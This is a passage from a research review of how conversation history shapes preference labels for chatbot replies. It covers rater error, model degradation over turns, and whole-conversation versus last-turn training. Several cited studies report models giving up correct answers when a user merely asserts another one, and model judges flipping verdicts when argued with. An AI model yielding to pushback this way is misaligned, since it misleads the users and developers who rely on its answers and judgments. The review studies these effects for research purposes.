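These raters scored one reply at a time. If missing history makes a rater score both replies in a pair too high, the preference label may stay the same.

This version of the cooking app example has no system prompt. The user mentioned being vegetarian two turns ago and now asks what to make tonight. A rater scores three possible replies from 1 to 5. The scores are invented.

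| Reply | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken stir-fry, clear recipe | 4 | 2 |
| Beef stew, vague recipe | 3 | 1 |
| Mushroom curry, vague recipe | 3 | 3 |

Hiding the history adds two points to both the stir-fry and the stew, so the stir-fry still wins by one point and the label doesn't change. When the stir-fry is compared with the mushroom curry, however, it wins 4–3 without the history and loses 3–2 with it, because the hidden remark counts against the stir-fry but not the curry.

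Without history, the average rating is too high in both comparisons, so a finding that raters become more generous can't show how many preferences would flip. The yes/no relevance question makes this harder to determine, because a rater who knew the user was vegetarian would mark both meat dishes as irrelevant without recording which was better.

Raters who can't see the history can also be too harsh, as with the chickpea curry reply that opened with "Since you don't eat meat". Longer chatbot replies have much more room for remarks like this than short movie recommendations do, and raters without the history would tend to mark down the replies that used it well.

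*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) is closer to the question because its raters, both people and models, chose between two replies. The queries were vague, and some raters also saw a list of follow-up questions and answers that clarified what the user wanted. This context raised agreement among raters by 3 to 10 percentage points and changed win rates enough to reverse the ranking of some pairs of models. Context can therefore change preferences as well as ratings. However, these raters were given the relevant facts in a list, whereas someone reading a real chat has to notice them first. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) used a similar design for safety scores, either showing or hiding the user's circumstances, but a model did the scoring.

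Ratings and choices can also diverge when the same people give both. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 participants work through a negotiation exercise. At each turn, participants chose between a scripted reply by a human author and one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, then rated both. The gap in overall quality ratings widened in the human author's favor by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, a statistically significant trend. The share of participants who preferred the model's reply showed no significant trend and fluctuated between turns, from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19.

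The analysis may have missed a modest trend in choices because it used only 23 data points, one per turn, while the ratings numbered in the hundreds. The experiment also didn't vary how much history participants saw. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a steady change in ratings will produce an equally steady change in preferences.

Agreement figures from the 40-conversation study don't carry over well to preference judgments of chatbot replies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets of chatbot replies and reported a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both below every relevance and usefulness figure in the 40-conversation study. Weighted and unweighted kappas aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense. Whether a movie fits a request is a fairly narrow question, while two people who have read the same chat can still disagree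 about which reply is better. Showing them the whole conversation removes one source of disagreement, but their tastes can still differ.

### Long conversations and tired raters

The "full" history in the 40-conversation study was only about 100 words long (seven messages of 14 words on average). Preference datasets often contain much longer histories, up to the 2,000 words that Wang and colleagues allowed. The study is therefore a poor test of whether reading too much history makes human raters worse.

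There is little direct evidence on longer chats. There appears to be no published experiment in which human raters compare the same two chatbot replies with different amounts of real conversation history. There also doesn't seem to be a good measurement of how agreement on preferences changes with the number of turns.

The closest figures on agreement come from *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behavior in AI tutors. Human raters agreed less on multi-turn conversations than on single-turn ones in all three subjects and at all three stages of review. The differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.06 in Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters. The researchers think raters found it hard to say when in a conversation the risk arose, or whether an early turn was already harmful or just a step in the teaching. However, these were safety labels, not preference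 judgments. The single-turn and multi-turn items were also different material, so harder cases may explain the gap as much as longer reading does.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, collected pairwise preferences. Its three raters agreed with one another on 49% to 63% of comparisons, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. The researchers attribute this to genuine differences in preference among people who had read the same conversation. The agreement figures aren't broken down by conversation length, so they can't show whether raters agreed less on longer conversations.

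There is more evidence about workload, but most of it comes from researchers explaining why they shortened the task. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters compared pairs of tutoring conversations, some of which originally ran to 60 turns. In internal testing, longer conversations took much longer to rate because raters kept going back and forth between the two. The researchers therefore cut every conversation to five turns, reasoning that the first few turns usually set the tone. They acknowledged that this sometimes left too little to judge, and allowed raters to answer "Both are Equal". Even at five turns, they expected 30 pairs to take 45 to 60 minutes.

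*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual preferences, limited conversations to three to five turns to avoid overloading its raters. Lu and colleagues kept all 23 turns but split them into two sessions, and each participant took only one, because a pilot suggested that judging every pair in one sitting could cause fatigue. The instructions for *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2025) warned raters about possible "mild fatigue or cognitive strain" and told them to take breaks.

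These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how much worse a tired rater's labels are. They also leave less evidence about long conversations, where it would be most valuable. A rater is more likely to miss a remark from turn 2 when judging a reply at turn 30 than at turn 4, and studies that stop at turn 5 can't measure that difference.

Raters who skip the history are harder to detect than raters who are tired. Siro and colleagues asked raters to count the messages on the screen and name the last movie mentioned in the reply under review, and they rejected 10% of the submitted tasks. A rater could pass both checks without reading the earlier messages. That rater would probably give the same generous ratings as raters who were shown no history, but the dataset would record those ratings as based on the full conversation.

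## How do earlier assistant replies affect the judgment of a new one?

Most of the conversation history shown to a rater is the chatbot's own writing. In Meta's Llama 3 data, the average reply is about six times as long as the user's latest message. Earlier replies can affect a preference label in three ways. They change what counts as a good reply, they change what the chatbot writes next, and they may sway the rater.

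Researchers measure how earlier replies affect what the chatbot writes by changing the history it receives while keeping the rater's view the same. To measure the effect on the rater, they keep the candidate replies the same and change what else the rater sees. If the verdict changes, the new one may still be correct, because an earlier reply can make a candidate better or worse.

### Promises and mistakes

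Suppose the cooking assistant had told the user to leave cooked rice on the counter overnight, which is unsafe because bacteria can grow in the rice. The user now asks, "What should I make tonight?" One candidate reply suggests fried rice with the leftovers. The other tells the user to throw out any rice from the counter, admits that the earlier advice was wrong, and suggests a chickpea curry. A rater who has read the bad advice should prefer the second reply, but one who sees only the user's messages may mark it down for its strange opening.

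Promises in earlier replies also affect how a new one is judged. If the assistant agreed to give all quantities in grams, a recipe in cups breaks that promise, even if the recipe is otherwise good. But consistency with earlier replies isn't always good. If the assistant had wrongly assumed that the user was vegan, a candidate reply that kept that assumption would repeat the error.

### What the chatbot writes next

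In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots depend on their earlier replies by removing those replies from the conversation history. They sampled 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, on subjects from math and coding to creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three smaller models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) wrote new replies from the second turn on, both with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. In one reduced version, the placeholder "Response provided" replaced every earlier reply, and the model was instructed by a system prompt to focus on the latest message.

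GPT-5 then compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history reply, in random order, for quality and relevance to the topic. It always read the full original conversation, so only the replies changed. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history.

| What the model saw besides the latest message | Comparable quality | Comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
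| The previous turn only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a lenient standard here. It includes cases where the reduced version did significantly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points. If each result had a margin of error of 3 points, the reduced version could do 16 points worse and still count as comparable.

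Removing all the earlier replies therefore lowered quality somewhat, and the size of the drop depended on what the user was asking. GPT-5 sorted the users' later messages into three types. Huang and colleagues broke down the results by type for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models whose replies got worse overall without the assistant's side of the history.

| Type of message | Example | Share | Replies written without the earlier replies |
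|---|---|---|---|
| New request | "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?" | 36.4% | about as good |
| Follow-up with concrete feedback | "Use Python instead of Java for the code example" | 30.5% | won roughly 40% (Qwen3-4B) or 30% (GPT-5.2) |
| Follow-up without concrete feedback | "Reflect on your response" | 33.1% | won roughly 40% (Qwen3-4B) or 30% (GPT-5.2) |

The judge could also declare a tie, so a 30% win rate doesn't mean that replies written with the full history won the other 70%. The researchers read 50 of the follow-ups that the model won without seeing the earlier replies, and found that many of the requests could be answered using the user's messages alone.

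One of the researchers checked the model judge by scoring 80 of its comparisons by hand, and agreed with it on quality in 74 cases (92.5%) and on topic in 75. With a sample of 80, the plausible range for agreement on quality is roughly 85% to 97%, and a member of the research team is a weaker check than independent raters would be. The judge also read the reasoning traces of the three smaller models, which users would not normally compare. It criticized some of Qwen3-4B's answers for stopping mid-sentence. The researchers had capped that model's output at 1,024 tokens, so shorter replies may have had an extra advantage.

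Earlier replies sometimes made new ones worse. In one conversation, the user asked for code using UMAP, a technique for simplifying complex data, and later asked for a different technique, t-SNE. The model got the new version right without the old code in its history, but with it, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong and introduced a bug. A model judge flagged carry-over of this kind, including repeated false facts and ignored corrections, in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

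Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases of the three most common kinds and swapped the earlier replies for unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them, so the sheer length of the history was probably not to blame. (Some of the errors would presumably have disappeared on any second attempt.)

A preference label can easily miss this harm. If both candidates continue the same flawed code, both may contain the bug, and a flaw they share doesn't affect which one is preferred.

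### How early mistakes persist

An assistant's early wrong guess can damage a whole conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into small pieces. One instruction was a math problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked how long the boy needed to prepare for a snowball fight, then revealed the rates and the target of 60 snowballs over later turns.

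Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower when the models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. When all the pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then kept those assumptions after the user supplied the real details. In the code and math tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The early attempts may not have caused the lower scores, because problems that invite an early guess may differ from those that don't.

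A test with GPT-4o gives stronger evidence. On four of the tasks, it scored 90.9 with the list and 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time. When the simulated user repeated every piece at the end, it scored 76.6. That last message contained everything GPT-4o needed, so the earlier exchange, including any wrong attempts, probably explains why it still scored 14 points lower than with the list.

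Even the programs that worked were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. Some model judges favor longer replies, so a rater could reward a program for code left over from an earlier attempt.

The cause is somewhat disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than the models' lack of ability. That gap could explain why a model first makes a wrong assumption, but it doesn't rule out that the model's own replies then make things worse.

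Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested the effect of earlier assistant replies. They used the same kind of conversation with five models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse than when given the full instruction. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged."

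On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing earlier assistant replies with "Acknowledged" turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The net gain was 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. Padding "Acknowledged" to the length of the original reply had nearly the same average effect in a smaller sample, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

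Results for individual tasks differed widely from the average. Scores rose by 22 points for writing commands to other software and fell by 13 points for writing programs, perhaps because a program can usefully build on an earlier draft. Some of the reversals are noise. The researchers changed single replies, then repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects. Only 43 of those had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

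### Can earlier replies sway the rater?

Huang and colleagues compared the same candidate replies again, this time with a judge that saw only the user's messages. Candidates written without access to the assistant's earlier replies now often did about as well as those written with it. Showing the judge the earlier replies had therefore helped the candidates that built on them.

This may have been fair, since a judge can't notice a broken promise without seeing the promise. The judge may also have favored whatever resembled the text it had just read. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

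In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions with an answer key, on subjects such as logic and medicine. They then paired each answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The original answer was correct in about half of the pairs. In the conversation version, the conflicting answer and its reasoning were sent as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, the model saw the question and both answers in one message and had to choose the more accurate answer. The table shows how often each model chose the conflicting answer.

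| Model | In conversation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation, though the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave way less often. A bare assertion such as "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time, far more often than a full argument in formal language.

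Models were sometimes right to give way, because the user was correct about half the time. On average, models abandoned a correct answer in 45.2% of cases in conversation and 31.1% side by side. They replaced a wrong answer with the correct one in 66.4% of cases in conversation and 55.7% side by side. If half the original answers were correct and models otherwise kept them, final accuracy would be about 61% in conversation and 62% side by side. Overall accuracy would therefore be almost the same, even though models changed their answers more often in conversation.

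These results apply only partly to preference labels, because each model was responding to a user's challenge to its own answer, while a model judge normally reads a conversation it took no part in.

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by asking models both whether a statement was correct and whether the speaker who made it was correct. Qwen-2.5-7B accepted correct claims 15.8 points more often when they came from a speaker, but it also accepted incorrect claims 18.0 points more often, so its average accuracy barely changed. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o mini showed the same tendency, and GPT-4o showed almost none overall.

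GPT-4o became less likely to agree with speakers on graduate-level science and more likely to agree with them in personal disputes. Across the models, the largest shifts came from changing whether the speaker was a human or an AI. The researchers suspect that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. If so, a model judging a chat transcript may accept the user's claims more readily than the assistant's earlier replies.

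In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged 100 pairs of chatbot replies and then received a message disputing the verdict. When the message argued for the losing reply, 49% of verdicts flipped, although the judges rarely changed their verdicts when simply asked to reconsider. In a second test, the researchers picked which reply to argue for without regard to the first verdict. In that test, 19.4% of verdicts changed, but the judges chose the reply the message argued for no more often than after a neutral request. The conversation was with the judge and not part of the chats being judged, so the results are mainly a reason to be suspicious of verdicts obtained by arguing.

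Taking part in a conversation doesn't always change a model's judgment much. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models that discussed a personal dispute with one of the people involved against models that only read the same facts. The models in the discussion made more errors when that person was at fault, but the difference was sizable for only two models when averaged over cases where the person was and wasn't at fault. Nobody appears to have exactly repeated Kim and Khashabi's comparison using newer models, and none of these experiments tested whether human raters are swayed in the same way.

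### One vote on two conversations

In the original Chatbot Arena format, each model continued its own conversation and the visitor cast one vote. The visitor may have based that vote on the first replies rather than the final ones.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose two models, A and B, each give two replies, and the visitor adds up the differences in quality. Let *d*₁ be A's lead in the first turn and *d*₂ its lead in the second. With the same logistic function as before,

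$$P(A \text{ wins the vote})=\sigma(d_1+d_2)$$

If A leads by 1.0 after the first turn and B is better by 0.6 in the second, A still leads by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 overall and wins about 60% of the votes. On the second reply alone, A would win only σ(−0.6), or about 35%. A developer who attributed the vote to the final reply would usually train a reward model to prefer the worse reply.

Very different conversations can produce the same result, as these invented figures show.

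| A's lead in turn one | A's lead in turn two | A's share of votes on the whole | A's share on the second reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 55% |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 60% | 71% |

Collecting more votes of this kind would measure the total more precisely but would never show how it splits between the turns. A separate vote after the first turn would help show the split. In the first row, A would win about 73% of those votes.

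Real visitors probably don't weigh every turn equally, either. If they gave the first turn half its weight, A's total in the first row would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the same replies from both models would give A about 48% of votes instead of 60%.

Adding up the turns also assumes that each reply's value is independent of the replies before it, which is often false. B's second reply might be good because it corrects a mistake in B's first reply. The same correction would be confusing after A's first reply, which didn't make that mistake. A fair comparison of the last replies therefore needs the same history for both, and some model has to write that history.

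### Histories written by another model

Many preference datasets and tests use conversation histories that a different model wrote. This makes comparisons fair in one sense, since every model starts from the same history. But in actual use a chatbot continues from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes, and another model's history may not show how well it handles them.

In an invented example, a fluent chatbot scores 90 out of 100 after a clean history and 40 after a history with a serious mistake. A steadier chatbot scores 85 and 50. Of the borrowed histories, 5% contain a serious mistake. When the chatbots write their own histories, the fluent one makes a serious mistake in 30% of conversations and the steadier one in 10%.

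| Chatbot | Average score with borrowed histories | Average score with its own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Steady | 83.3 | 81.5 |

The borrowed histories put the fluent chatbot ahead, but users would be better off with the steady one.

Huang and colleagues found that whether seeing earlier replies helped a model depended on who wrote them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better when they could see the replies in the original conversations, which came from GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and similar models. When the history contained their own replies instead, both did better with those replies hidden. The simplest explanation is that the larger models' replies were more useful to build on. However, in the test with the models' own replies, the judge read each candidate reply under its own conversation, so part of the change may have come from the judge.

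The same mismatch affects training. A chatbot changes as it trains, so histories from an older version become less like the conversations it now produces. This difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it later receives is usually called *covariate shift*. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) proposes a method called REFUEL, which repeatedly generates new conversations with the current version of the chatbot and trains on those. A reward model has a similar problem if its labels come from one chatbot's conversations and it then scores replies in another's.

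When a chatbot re-generates the earlier replies in a conversation, it is trained or tested on the kinds of mistakes it actually makes. But the old labels no longer apply, because raters chose between replies to a different conversation. Developers need new labels, and may need them again after each major change to the chatbot. The work is also slower, because the chatbot has to write every earlier reply in order before the one being judged. And if two chatbots each write their own history, their last replies are no longer compared on equal terms.

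The user's messages are harder to replace. If developers keep the original ones, some may not fit the new replies, as can happen in HelpSteer3-Preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their replays, which is that a real user might have written something else after a different reply. A simulated user can respond to the new replies, sometimes cheaply. Laban and colleagues estimate that their 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000, or 2.5 cents each. But their simulated user always supplied the next piece of information, even when the assistant had made a mistake. A real user might have complained, explained the problem again or given up.

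## Should raters compare the last reply or the whole conversation?

Most public preference data comes from last-turn comparisons. The rater reads only one history and two replies, and the label shows exactly which reply was better. But some replies only prove useful later. A clarifying question can seem low-effort next to a full answer until the user has responded to it. A whole-conversation comparison captures that later benefit, but it gives the rater more to read, and the label doesn't show which reply made the preferred conversation better.

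### A question that pays off later

Suppose a new user of the cooking app asks what to make tonight. There is no system prompt. The user can't eat dairy and has only chickpeas, spinach and rice, but hasn't said so. In conversation A the chatbot suggests a recipe at once, and in conversation B it asks a question first. A rater scores each reply from 1 to 5 before seeing what comes next. The scores are invented.

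| Turn | Conversation A | Score | Conversation B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipe for creamy mushroom pasta | 4 | Question about ingredients and foods to avoid | 2 |
| 2 | The same pasta with oat cream, after the user mentions dairy | 4 | Recipe for chickpea and spinach curry | 5 |
| 3 | Recipe for the same curry, after the user lists the ingredients | 5 | Advice on freezing the leftovers | 4 |

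Comparing only the latest replies at the first turn favors A by 4 to 2. Adding up the scores from all three turns also favors A, by 13 to 11, because each of its replies was sensible given the information the chatbot had. But the user in B got a usable recipe one turn sooner and never had to reject one. A rater who compared the finished conversations would probably choose B.

The label for B doesn't identify which replies led to the win. If a developer treated every reply in the winning conversation as good and every reply in the losing one as bad, training would reward the curry recipe in B and penalize the same recipe in A. It would also reward the advice on freezing leftovers, which had little to do with the win. Working out which replies contributed to an outcome is called *credit assignment*.

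With enough conversations, these errors partly cancel out, because helpful replies appear more often in winning conversations. But the signal about any one reply is weak. If *n* replies contribute equally and independently to a conversation's quality, each accounts for only 1/*n* of the variation in it. In a conversation with ten replies, each accounts for 10%, and the other 90% is noise when judging that reply.

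### Early comparisons of turn and conversation ratings

Researchers compared the two kinds of rating before ChatGPT existed. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) used spoken conversations between members of the public and a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Outside annotators read the transcripts, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The users had rated their own conversations on the same scale when they ended.

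The average of the annotators' turn ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with their conversation ratings, but only 0.16 with the users' ratings. The turn ratings therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in the users' ratings. The 0.50 correlation may also be inflated, because annotators rated the turns and the whole conversation in the same task.

The researchers suggest that users forgot earlier parts of a spoken conversation, while annotators could reread the transcript but couldn't hear anyone's tone of voice. Software that estimated users' feelings from their words and voices did better, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings. Outsiders who carefully label each turn can therefore miss much of what made a conversation good or bad for the user.

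Later turns also seem to count for more when people rate a whole conversation. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues reported this in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), and *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), by Smith, Hsu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in six-turn text chats. Crowdworkers rated every reply and then the chatbot overall, and ratings of later replies generally predicted the overall rating more strongly. Smith, Hsu and colleagues suspect a recency bias, in which people give too much weight to what they read last. In a conversation with a goal, the extra weight could also be reasonable, since the last turns show whether the user got what they needed.

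Smith and colleagues also compared last-turn and whole-conversation choices, using versions of Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. In one method, crowdworkers chatted and chose between two replies at every turn. In the other, they read two finished conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to. The table shows how often crowdworkers chose the version that the researchers expected to be better.

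| Advantage of the expected winner | Choices at each turn | Choices between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% |
| More parameters | 49% | 56% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | 93% | 70% |

For the middle column, a chatbot won a conversation if raters chose it on more turns, not counting the first turn, which was usually a greeting. The researchers counted this way because it separated the chatbots most clearly.

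The chatbot without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. The researchers think people noticed this easily in the middle of a chat but were more likely to overlook it when reading a finished one. Both methods picked up the effect of longer replies well, and the small difference between model sizes was slightly clearer when raters compared whole conversations. There were no known correct answers, so a higher percentage means only that the method was more sensitive to a difference the researchers expected.

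The two methods took raters about the same amount of time. For each pair of chatbots and each question, raters spent an average of 5.7 hours on turn choices and 6.0 hours on conversation choices. But the conversations had only six short turns, and the gap would probably widen with today's much longer replies.

### Waiting a turn before choosing

A rater can also compare two replies to the same history after seeing how the conversation continues from each. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspect that standard preference labels are one reason chatbots guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. For example, a chatbot asked about "football" may assume the user means the American game.

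The researchers used factual questions for which human annotators had given several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A model played each user and replied to the chatbot's clarifying question, and the chatbot then gave its final answer. The researchers labeled as better whichever first reply led the most users to the answer they wanted. If three of five users meant soccer, a direct answer about soccer would satisfy three, so a clarifying question that led four to the answer they wanted would be labeled better. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

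To test the labels, the researchers trained three small models to ask clarifying questions and ranked the candidate questions in two ways. One ranking came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other used the final answers after the next turn. The table shows answer F1 (0 to 100), which combines the share of the chatbot's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

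| Base model | Before preference training | Single-turn reward model | Outcome after the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on the outcome did better by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Part of that advantage probably came from the answer key, since the outcome labels relied on the correct answer for every user and the reward model didn't have those answers. A human rater who waited a turn would know what they had meant by their question, but might not know whether the answer was right.

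Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with 32.8 for the version that always asked. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply for its estimated long-term contribution. In a study with 201 people, the resulting chatbot raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. This is encouraging because real people took part, whereas Zhang and colleagues relied on simulated users.

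### The formal case for comparing conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue that raters should compare only finished conversations, not label individual turns. They point out that a reply's quality can depend heavily on what follows, so labels on individual turns may introduce harmful biases. For example, a salesperson's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but work well as part of a negotiation.

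In their formal version, a *policy*, written π, is a chatbot's complete way of replying, with a probability for each possible reply to each history. Two policies each hold a conversation from the same opening, and P(π beats π′) is the probability that a rater prefers the conversation held by π. The goal is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

For each policy π, the inner part finds the rival π′ that does best against it. The outer part then picks the policy whose worst result is as good as possible. Any policy wins exactly 50% of the time against itself, so its worst result cannot exceed 50%. The best policy reaches that limit, so it wins at least half the time against every rival.

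This goal makes sense even when preferences are circular, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Suppose chatbot A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each chatbot then wins only 30% of the time against one of the others. But a policy that picks one of the three at random for each conversation wins 50% of the time against any of them. Against A, for example, it wins 50% of the time when it picks A, 30% when it picks B and 70% when it picks C, which averages to 50%.

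Training still has to improve individual replies, so the method works out a value for each one from the conversation preferences:

$$Q(h,y)=\text{average of }P(\text{the finished conversation beats }\pi')\text{ after reply }y\text{ to history }h$$

Here *h* includes the user's latest message, and the chatbot continues the conversation as usual after reply *y*. The rival is the chatbot's own current policy, starting again from the opening. In the cooking example, suppose the chatbot opens with a question half the time and a recipe half the time. If conversations that open with a question win 60% of the time and those that open with a recipe win 40%, the average is 50%. Opening with a question is 10 points above average, so training makes it more likely.

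The full method also penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. Shani and colleagues proved that their algorithm, MTPO, reaches the best policy for this penalized goal when every possible conversation state can be listed in a table. They used an approximation for real language models.

Estimating these values takes a lot of computation. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional support chatbots, notes that fair comparisons at every turn would require the conversation to branch each time. With two possible replies per turn, ten turns give 1,024 paths. *MICA* instead combines an estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go with an immediate reward for each turn. *EIBench* (2026) bases its turn rewards on changes in a simulated user's emotions and in the user's relationship with the chatbot. Immediate rewards make it clearer which replies deserve credit, but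 they can bring back the original problem, since a clarifying question may annoy the user slightly before it helps.

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues built a simulation called Education Dialogue, in which a model playing a teacher explained a topic to a model playing a student. The student learned best in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher had to discover. Google's Gemini Ultra compared pairs of finished lessons using a description of good teaching. For the main single-turn baseline, the judge compared two replies at each turn and considered their likely effect on the whole lesson.

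When the researchers trained both teachers with standard reinforcement learning from a reward model, the one that learned from conversation labels won 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. A variant of MTPO did better, beating the single-turn baseline 72% of the time with the smaller model and more than 90% with the larger one.

A second baseline was closer to the approach of Zhang and colleagues. The researchers continued the lesson after each of two replies and labeled the replies by how the lessons turned out. Conversation-level training still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, as scored by a smaller judge. The researchers suggest that such labels go out of date as the teacher's behavior changes, and that comparing replies within one lesson doesn't show whether a completely different lesson would have been better.

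The test gave conversation-level training some advantage because Gemini Ultra both provided the training labels and judged the main results, comparing whole lessons each time. The researchers reply that matching Gemini's preferences was the stated goal. That goal is fair for testing an algorithm, but meeting it doesn't show that students would learn more.

In a second simulation, a model sold cars, and the sale price provided an objective measure of success. MTPO was trained only on judgments of which of two conversations was better, yet it scored 57.1 in one setup and 58.6 in another, compared with 58.4 for training directly on the price. Whole-conversation labels can therefore be enough when the outcome is clear, although few chatbot conversations end with an outcome as clear as a price.

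### Simulating pairs that differ in several turns

Whole-conversation labels from people are expensive, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, looked for a way to generate them automatically. They started with the Skywork preference dataset, which mostly contains single-turn pairs and longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Their method adds pairs that differ in several turns:

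1. Take a conversation from the dataset and keep a random number of its opening turns.
2. Make two copies. In each copy, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user and writes the next message.
3. In the "chosen" copy, Gemini also plays the assistant and replies normally.
4. In the "rejected" copy, a hidden instruction tells Gemini to invent a request that is closely related to the user's but different, and to answer that one well.
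5. Keep the reply, remove the hidden instruction, and repeat for up to five turns.

If the user asked how to store cooked rice, the rejected reply might give excellent advice on storing uncooked rice. It would be as well written as the preferred reply, so a reward model couldn't use clumsy sentences to distinguish them.

After removing conversations that were too long, the researchers had about 31,000 new pairs to add to the 73,000 original ones. They trained two reward models from Google's Gemma 2 9B, one on the original pairs and one on the combined set. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the second didn't benefit from extra training time.

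They then tested the reward models with a method called best-of-N. Gemini played the user in conversations that each began with one of 1,000 prompts from two existing datasets. At each of three turns, a Gemma chatbot wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one to continue from. Gemini then compared the finished conversations two at a time, in both orders. It preferred those guided by the reward model trained with the added pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

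In this test, the reward model had to choose between replies to the same history, before the user had reacted. A simulated user who gets an answer to the wrong question is likely to ask again, so a reward model could learn from the training pairs to give low scores to conversations in which users repeat themselves. This shortcut would help it recognize a failed conversation but not choose the next reply.

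With the added pairs, overall accuracy on RewardBench, a test set made up mostly of single-turn comparisons, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Harder chat | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Safety | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 78.6% | 82.5% |

The researchers hadn't expected the gain in reasoning. They suggest that coherent, logically structured conversations helped the reward model assess reasoning steps, but they didn't test this.

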